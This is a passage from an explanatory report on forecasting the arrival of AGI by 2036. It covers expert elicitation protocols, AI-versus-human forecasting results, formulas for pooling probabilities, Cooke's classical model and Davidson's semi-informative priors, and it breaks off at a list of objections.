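3. **Ask for low, high and best values, in that order.** An expert might say that the probability could reasonably be as low as 5% or as high as 40%, with a best estimate of 15%. They should also give dates, so that analysts can draw the whole curve.
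4. **Exchange reasons.** A facilitator shows the group its anonymous answers and asks for the arguments behind the highest and lowest. This often reveals that two people have read the question differently.
5. **Collect private revisions.** The experts answer again, alone, so that nobody has to back down in public or agree with a senior colleague.

Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each year of a four-year forecasting tournament. In an experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980), people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback.

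In the 1980 experiment, better calibration carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Training an AI researcher on general-knowledge questions may therefore do little to improve their forecast of AGI. Questions about next year's AI results would be closer to the subject, but they still cover a much shorter period than ten years.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers have turned these steps into several standard protocols. The oldest is Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Researchers in Australia developed IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") largely for environmental questions. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, whose users include drug companies.

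| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private questionnaire | Private low, high and best values | Private limits, median and quartiles |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written feedback over several rounds | Open discussion of anonymous estimates, often online | Workshop with a trained facilitator |
| Final step | Private answers, usually until they stop changing much | One private revision | The group agrees on one curve |
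| Result | Usually the median | Usually the average | What an impartial observer of the discussion should believe |

The last row matters most for AGI. In Delphi and IDEA, experts can still disagree at the end, and the organizers combine their answers with a formula. In SHELF, the experts try to agree on the view a rational outsider would hold after hearing everyone. SHELF works well if discussion resolves most of the disagreement, but a group that includes both LEAP's economists and AI safety leaders might agree only on a probability distribution that none of them believes.

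Delphi has been tested the most. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the tests in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of first estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Delphi beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. They counted wins, so their review does not show how large the typical gain was.

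In a 2018 test of IDEA, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, in eight groups, to forecast 14 events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were nearly always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, teams that could share reasons were 23% more accurate than people working alone, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). This result supports discussion, the central step in IDEA, although the teams did not follow IDEA exactly. Fewer studies have tested SHELF's accuracy, partly because its users often need estimates of quantities that nobody can check soon.

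Experts who talk to each other usually end up closer together, whether or not they have become more accurate. In an early Delphi study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. No such attack took place, so the final range was never tested. A panel on AGI should publish its first estimates as well as its last, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came from discussion.

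None of these tests shows that structured elicitation improves ten-year forecasts, because they used factual questions or events that researchers could check fairly soon. A convincing long-range test would have to assign experts at random to different procedures, ask all of them many ten-year questions, and wait for the outcomes. The case for using a protocol on AGI is that it removes known mistakes, such as misread questions and anchoring, which presumably do harm at any range. But we can't assume that a forecast for 2036 would improve by the 6–11% found for training or the 23% found for teamwork.

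### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as skilled people. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
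| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, but that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how this and other results changed the mind of a forecaster who had doubted AI a year earlier and now works with an AI forecasting company.

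Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. Many of the test questions concern topics with plenty of past data, such as sports results and temperature records. AI systems may also have copied the prediction-market prices that came with some questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

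*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters added to the market prices they were given. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, none clearly beat those prices after allowing for the number of comparisons. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, so the result does not show that people are better. Matching skilled people on these questions may therefore not require much independent judgement.

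Copying is less of a concern in the Metaculus contest, but its questions are also short-term. The spring tournament had 297, all about events due between January and May 2026. An AI system can do well on such questions by searching the news thoroughly and noticing that most things change little in a few months, but neither skill helps much in estimating the probability of AGI by 2036.

No AI system has a record of ten-year forecasts, because none that could forecast well existed ten years ago. Testing today's systems on old questions does not solve this, since their training data may include the outcomes. That data also includes the same surveys, essays and interviews that the experts have read. If an AI system gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2036, much of that estimate may come from human forecasts that an analyst has already counted.

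## How should many experts' estimates be combined into one probability?

Suppose five experts put the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. A planner who needs a single figure has to combine, or pool, these estimates. The three most common formulas give 10%, 14% and 25%.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

The mean and the median are calculated directly from the experts' probabilities. The third formula, the geometric mean of odds, uses the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The formula multiplies the *n* experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

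| Method | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 80) / 5 | 25.2% |
| Median | The middle answer | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.4286 × 4)^(1/5) = 0.159, then 0.159 / 1.159 | 13.7% |

The mean and the geometric mean usually differ by less than three percentage points when every estimate lies between 10% and 90%. Here they differ by more than 11 points because extreme answers affect the two means differently.

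| Change to one expert's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest falls from 1% to 0.1% | 25.0% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Lowest falls from 1% to 0% | 25.0% | 10% | 0% |
| Highest rises from 80% to 99% | 29.0% | 10% | 23.2% |

The mean is almost the same whether an expert says 1% or 0.1%, but one high answer can raise it a lot. The expert who said 80% contributes 16 of its 25 percentage points. The median depends only on the middle answer, however extreme the others are, so if the middle expert had said 25% instead of 10%, it would rise by 15 points. Using the geometric mean assumes that experts who give extreme answers have good reasons for them. A single 0% therefore makes the combined estimate 0%, even if that expert only meant "very unlikely".

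The mean is exactly right if one of the experts must be correct and we have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the mean, gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and cannot tell whom to trust. Giving each expert a 50% chance of being right yields 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean is 3.2%.

The mean also keeps forecasts for different periods consistent. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and another 1% chance in the next five years, while a second expert gives 40% and 10%. The means are 20.5% and 5.5%, which add up to 26%, the mean of the experts' ten-year totals. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each period and converting back to probabilities gives a total of 10.8%, but applying the same method to the ten-year totals gives 12.5%.

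The geometric mean of the experts' odds handles new evidence better, because it gives the same result whether we pool before or after the update. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. With the mean of their probabilities, pooling before the update gives 40% and pooling after it gives 33%.

The geometric mean of odds has also been slightly more accurate in practice. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by more than changing the formula did. This suggests that for AGI, removing forecasts made before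 autumn 2026 could matter more than the choice of average.

These tests used questions with much shorter time horizons than AGI by 2036, and the survey answers of 0% suggest that some AI researchers do not choose small numbers carefully. The mean therefore seems the better default for AGI, as long as it is reported with the median to show how much of the result comes from a few high answers.

### Extremizing

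An average of experts' probabilities is never farther from 50% than the most confident expert's estimate. But if experts hold separate pieces of evidence that point the same way, the combined evidence may justify more confidence than any of them has alone. Extremizing allows for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses a coin to show that the right combined estimate depends on whether the experts saw the same evidence. Every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at first. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each estimates a two-thirds chance that the next flip will land heads. The combined estimate should also be two thirds if they saw the same flip, but three quarters if they saw different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice.

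The usual method is to multiply the logarithm of the pooled odds by a factor greater than 1. In the coin example, a factor of about 1.6 turns two thirds into three quarters. For the five AGI experts, a factor of 1.5 changes the log-odds from −1.84 to −2.76, which lowers the probability from 13.7% to 6.0%.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a mathematical reason to expect extremizing, which means pushing the average away from 50%, to help. It models forecasters who each see part of the evidence and interpret it correctly. In this model, if some forecasters have more information than others, a small push is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it.

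Extremizing is justified when the experts have separate evidence and are well calibrated. AGI experts probably meet neither condition, since they share much of their evidence and have no record of ten-year forecasts. If they are overconfident, their answers are already too extreme.

Experts can disagree widely even when they have the same evidence. An expert who says 1% and one who says 80% have probably both seen AI's recent results in mathematics, but disagree about what those results imply for other work. Combining the estimates as if each expert had private information would count the same results several times.

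It is also uncertain whether extremizing should raise or lower the estimate. Extremizing away from 50% assumes that the experts would have said 50% before they saw any evidence. If they would have said 5%, their evidence has raised their estimates, and any evidence they hold separately should raise the pooled figure further. With the same factor of 1.5, extremizing away from 5% raises 13.7% to about 22%. On Metaculus, where about 36% of the questions resolved yes, extremizing away from 36% worked better than extremizing away from 50%.

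Past data don't establish the size of the factor either. In Satopää and colleagues' geopolitical data, the best value lay between 1.16 and 3.92. Applying those limits to the five experts' estimates gives 10.6% and less than 0.1%, respectively. A forecaster should not extremize the pooled AGI figure without evidence for a particular starting point and factor.

### Cooke's classical model

The formulas so far weight every expert equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Analysts have used this "classical model" for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

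The experts first answer seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who gives 200 as the 5th percentile thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 200. The analyst then computes two scores.

- **Calibration:** About 5% of the true values should fall below an expert's 5th percentiles, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did.
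- **Information:** This score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with a background range that is the same for everyone.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The pooled forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions.

Calibration affects the weights more than information does because it varies far more between experts. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the share of true values in each interval and *p* is the expected share, and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. If five of ten true values fall below an expert's medians, five fall above, and none falls outside the 5th and 95th percentiles, that expert scores 0.55. Another expert, whose ranges are so narrow that three true values fall below them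 and three above, scores 0.002. The first expert gets about 300 times the weight if their information scores are equal, and about 150 times if the second expert's is twice as high.

If only the experts who said 10% and 30% passed the cutoff, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the pooled probability of AGI by 2036 would be 18%. If one expert got all the weight, the pooled probability could be anywhere from 1% to 80%, depending on which expert it was.

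### Does weighting by performance work?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested the model on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. A standard statistical test rejected about three quarters of the experts as poorly calibrated.

Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, then scored the pooled forecasts on the rest to test how well the weights worked on new questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that strong would be about two in ten million. The gain came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was a little worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

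Much of the improvement in single best guesses came from pooling the experts' whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the full method's, and 1.46 times as large as those from pooling the distributions with equal weights. Weighting experts by their performance therefore reduced the typical error by only about another 12%.

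One seed question shows why pooling distributions helps. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote its largest test, so independent criticism matters. In 2008 Robert Clemen argued, from a small sample of studies, that performance weights did not beat equal weights on new questions. Others suspected that differences in experts' performance were mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, a real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only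 two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

However, the weights in a single study can be very unstable. A 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will affect sea level had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The analysts calculated the weights separately for every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received all the weight with some groups and none with others. The method can work well on average even when one panel's weights are unreliable.

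### Seed questions for AGI

As Colson and Cooke point out in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), people turn to expert judgement when other data do not exist, which makes its accuracy hard to check. For AGI by 2036, the ideal seed questions would be ten-year questions about AI that the experts answered years ago, but few experts have made such forecasts. Questions about what AI could do in 2016 test memory rather than forecasting skill, and new ten-year questions will not have answers until 2036.

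In practice, experts can be scored on questions about next year's AI results instead, but the answers to these questions tend to be correlated, and the calibration score is calculated as if ten benchmark results were ten independent tests. An expert who expected fast progress for a bad reason could score very well one year and very badly the next.

A panel could reduce these problems by mixing questions about AI capabilities with others about costs, regulation and adoption, and by asking about some older technologies. Even then, it would be safer to use the scores to give less weight to experts who do very badly than to rely only on the top scorer. LEAP will be able to try this as its questions resolve.

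### Fitting a curve to three answers

Pooling is harder when each expert gives three points on a probability curve, as in the 2023 ESPAI. Analysts had to fit a full curve to each expert's answers before they could combine answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats.

A researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The original analysis used gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. Adamczewski points out that such a curve can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three.

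| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve through the first two answers | 10% | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| Gamma curve through the last two answers | 35% | 50% | 90% |

The original analysis chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Here that would be close to the first curve, because missing the third answer by 10 points adds less squared error than missing the first by 25. But that curve removes the one-in-ten chance the researcher gave to HLMI taking more than a century. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents, and the worst curves were far off the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. The 10% answer is often the closest to a ten-year forecast.

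Gamma curves also reach 100% eventually, so they cannot represent someone who thinks AGI may never arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used the same curves for its 2019 survey, warns that this probably made its combined forecast too steep and advises caution about dates far in the future.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Better curves still matter when quoting an individual expert or a small panel, because there are fewer good fits to outweigh the bad ones.

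### Pooling the curves

Once each expert has a curve, analysts can average either the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging years can produce a forecast that none of the experts believes. If one expert's 90% range for AGI is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2060 to 2080, the average range is 2044 to 2056, which overlaps neither. Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended averaging years in 2013, but Cooke and colleagues call it a "very common and rather severe mistake". In ESPAI it would also fail because the few answers of "never" would dominate the average.

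The geometric mean of odds fails in ESPAI too, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Analysts can avoid this by capping extreme answers, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean with answers below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. The same cap would raise the five experts' geometric mean from 13.7% to 23.0%, close to their ordinary mean of 25.2%.

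That leaves the mean, which the original analysis used, and the median, which Adamczewski preferred. The median gives the same curve whether analysts take it across probabilities or across years. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is more accurate than the mean. The last row of this table uses both the median and his merger of the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL).

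| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling by the median gives a steeper curve than pooling by the mean. In the early years most respondents give low probabilities, and the minority who expect rapid progress raise the mean but not the median. In later years most give high probabilities, and the remaining sceptics lower the mean but not the median. The merged forecast can therefore reach 20% almost as late as the FAOL forecast but reach 80% before either of the others.

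The same researchers' answers can give very different ten-year forecasts, depending on how analysts combine them. A Weibull curve through the merged forecast's first two dates, corrected for the time since the survey, gives about a 7% chance by the end of 2036. The usual HLMI figures give about 25%.

Publishing two headline dates instead of one merged date also has problems. Sarma and colleagues lead their 2026 review with 2047 and give 2116 separately. They explain that full automation of labor also requires economic deployment, but the survey's instructions excluded deployment.

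### Showing the spread

A pooled probability should always appear with the range of answers behind it. Adamczewski's merged median for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many answers cluster near 0% and many others near 100%. A median that falls between two such groups may be far from almost everyone's answer, and it could move a long way if a few people switched groups.

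The charts in earlier ESPAI papers showed a 95% confidence interval around the mean, which indicates how much the mean might change with a different sample of researchers. Readers could easily mistake this interval for the range of expert opinion. With thousands of respondents the interval is narrow, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the answers and giving at least two points on the pooled curve, not just the year when it reaches 50%. With only five experts, a report can easily include every answer: "The mean is 25% and the median is 10%. The individual answers were 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%."

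### Finding the source of disagreement

The spread does not show why experts differ, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, presents a way to measure this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast economic growth overall and in each scenario.

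The method uses variance, a standard measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. Total variance is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance between their average forecasts, which measures disagreement. For a yes-or-no event, an expert who gives probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For the five AGI experts, the two parts are 0.103 and 0.085, so disagreement accounts for about 45% of the total.

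Karger and colleagues split both parts again, by whether the variance came from the pace of AI progress or from its effect on the economy. These are the results for US economic growth in 2030.

| | Which AI scenario happens | What growth will be in a given scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists | 0.3% | 16.1% |

The economists' disagreement about growth came far more from different views of how AI would affect it than from different views of AI progress. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

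But the economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. These differences hardly affected their growth forecasts because they expected fairly similar growth in all three scenarios, with medians of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends much more directly on AI progress, so the 0.3% figure should not be applied to it.

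The scenarios were also broad, so two economists imagining rapid progress might have had quite different AI systems in mind. The method would count that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the economists' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

A panel on AGI could use the same approach by asking about capability and commercial availability separately. Suppose two experts both give a 40% chance that AI able to do the work will exist by the end of 2036. One gives a 25% chance that, if it does, customers will be able to buy it by then, and the other gives 75%. Their overall forecasts are 10% and 30%, and they disagree only about availability. Another benchmark record would therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer, but evidence about how quickly companies release their most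 capable systems might.

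## What does the historical record suggest before any expert is asked?

An outside view is an estimate based on how similar cases turned out, without looking at the details of the case itself. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes writing a school textbook with colleagues in Israel. They thought they needed about two more years, but they took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them remembered that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

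An outside view, which forecasts AGI from the record of similar cases, is a useful check on experts, whose forecasts rely heavily on the latest AI systems. Kahneman's colleague could take an outside view of their textbook project because he knew of similar teams, but there is no agreed set of similar cases (a reference class) for AGI.

### How far the base rate moves

AGI is an ambitious research goal, and scientists have reached many such goals. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. AI research began at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so 75 years would end in 2031. But the list includes only goals that researchers eventually reached, so it can't show how often such goals fail.

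AGI might also change society as much as agriculture or the industrial revolution did. Two such events in about 12,000 years is a rate of 0.2% per decade. But most technological progress is recent, and a year in the Stone Age offered far fewer chances of a breakthrough than a year does now. Using the same two events, Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress and got a chance of about 1 in 130 for a single year around 1956, more than 40 times the simple yearly average.

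A sceptic might prefer to count past claims that a breakthrough was near. Herbert Simon's 1965 and Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecasts of artificial intelligence both failed. So did the computer scientist Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Other fields have a mixed record. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and no power station runs on it yet. But Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

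No claim that AGI was near has come true so far. This doesn't show that the next one has no chance of coming true, because the success rate would stay at zero until AGI arrived.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance, *p*, of arriving each year. Laplace's method starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A given *p* makes *n* failures in a row happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of *p*:

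∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

This is the same as pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the real record began.

AI researchers have now failed to produce AGI for 70 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1/72 for 2027. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

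Given the three failed claims, the rule gives the next claim a 1 in 5 chance of being right. A forecaster who found ten failed claims would get 1 in 12. Neither figure means much, because the people who made these claims often had the same reasons for optimism, and nobody has a complete list of the claims.

Laplace's rule also has an absurd starting point. Someone applying it at Dartmouth in 1956, before any failures, would have estimated a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have changed.

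### Starting with a lower chance

The remedy is to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, 1/*k*. Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2. For a larger *k*, the starting weights are proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 2), so small values of *p* get more weight and the average value of *p* is 1/*k*. After *n* failures, the weights are proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*k* + *n* − 2). This is the same formula with *k* + *n* in place of *k*, so the chance of success next year is 1/(*k* + *n*).

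The chance of failing for another *m* years is again a product that mostly cancels:

(*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n*) × … × (*k* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1) = (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within *m* years, *m*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1). This table uses 70 failed years and the ten years to the end of 2036.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
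|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI would shock someone who expected success in the first year or two. Someone who started with a probability of 1/300 for the first year would hardly be surprised, because that starting point implies even odds of AGI within 299 years.

### How Davidson chose the first-year chance

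Davidson used this formula to build his "semi-informative prior", a starting probability that uses a little historical knowledge but nothing about how AI works. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then used four reference classes to estimate the chance of success in the first year of research. The last column here applies each estimate to the ten years from December 2026.

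| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
| The same, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 4.8% |
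| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

The estimates for research goals come from asking how likely a field is to succeed over a long period. A 1/300 chance of success in the first year implies a 25% chance within a century, and 1/50 implies about 50% within 50 years. Davidson thought a serious field should be given at least a 3% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, which gives the lower bound.

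The limit of 1/100 is a check on the method. Davidson supposed that researchers in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and he expected an average of fewer than 0.5 to arrive per decade. If the method gave each one a 10% chance of arriving in a decade, it would predict one arrival per decade, more than twice what he expected.

The figure for mathematics is based on the best data, from an AI Impacts study of how long conjectures stayed open, but Davidson considered it the least relevant. It has also become a poor guide because it describes how fast human mathematicians solved problems, and AI solved hundreds of them in the autumn of 2026.

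Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess. He called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon, but he did not know what number those would give.

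Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the method by a research group that studies AI trends, stresses how much the conclusions depend on the choice of classes. It also mistakenly gives Davidson's first-year chance as 4% instead of 1/300. The 4% is the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 from his calculation for calendar years.

How quickly failures lower the estimate is a separate choice. Davidson's general formula for next year's chance is 1/(*k* + *n*/*v*), where *v* is the number of imaginary successes at the start. With a first-year chance of 1/100 and 50 failures, a *v* of 0.1 cuts the chance to 1/600, which he thought was an overreaction. A *v* of 1 cuts it to 1/150, and a *v* of 10 only to 1/105. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-year chance of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the ten-year figure only from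 2.6% to 2.2%.

### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year seems a poor measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other definitions of a "trial" (one chance for AGI to arrive).

In the first alternative, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. Davidson took this from a standard economic model of research, in which technology, *A*, improves at the rate δ*LA*^φ. Here *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If φ is below 1, as the data suggest, *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is all the research done so far. A 1% increase in *R* then always improves technology by the same percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. He assumed that equal percentage improvements have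 equal chances of producing AGI.

He set the chance per trial by assuming that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research had been growing at about 11%, so each year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years without AGI up to 2020 become 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. With *k* at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/499, or 8%, compared with 4% using calendar years. The same calculation from December 2026 gives 25/499, or 5%.

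The other alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. This raises the estimate further because computing power has grown faster than the number of researchers. To convert between the two, Davidson used OpenAI research showing that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. The resulting estimate was 7% by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

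He also based the chances on comparisons with biology. One version assigned AGI even odds of arriving by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another assigned even odds by the time a training run used as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. This second version counted failures only after a system had used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. AI developers had passed that threshold only recently, so there were few failures to count and the resulting probability was higher. Averaging the approaches gave 15%.

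Davidson admitted that these comparisons strayed from the spirit of the exercise. They depend on a theory of what AGI requires, which an outside view is supposed to leave out. Forecasts that use computing trends as direct evidence rely on such a theory much more.

### Where 8% and the range of 1% to 18% come from

For his central estimate, Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. A quick calculation gives 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or about 8%. The full version, which also adjusts the weights for the failures so far, gives 7.5%.

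| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| When the count starts | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
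| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns each combine several choices that move the estimate in the same direction, so Davidson considered both quite extreme. He set the weights by intuition. The range of 1% to 18% therefore shows how far the estimate moves when one person varies the inputs within limits he finds reasonable, and is not a statistical confidence interval.

If forecasters allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible, the one who was more optimistic in 1956 can be more pessimistic today. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, which starts with a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. The rule made 70 years of failure very unlikely, so by now the forecaster would be about 95% sure that AGI was impossible and would give only a 0.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. A forecaster who also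 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, but started with a first-year chance of 1/100, would now give a 3.9% chance.

### Objections and replies

**The start date is arbitrary.** People dreamed of thinking machines long before 1956, and computers powerful enough to match a brain did not become affordable, at around $1 billion, until about 2000. If every calendar year counts equally, the ten-year figure varies with the start date as follows.

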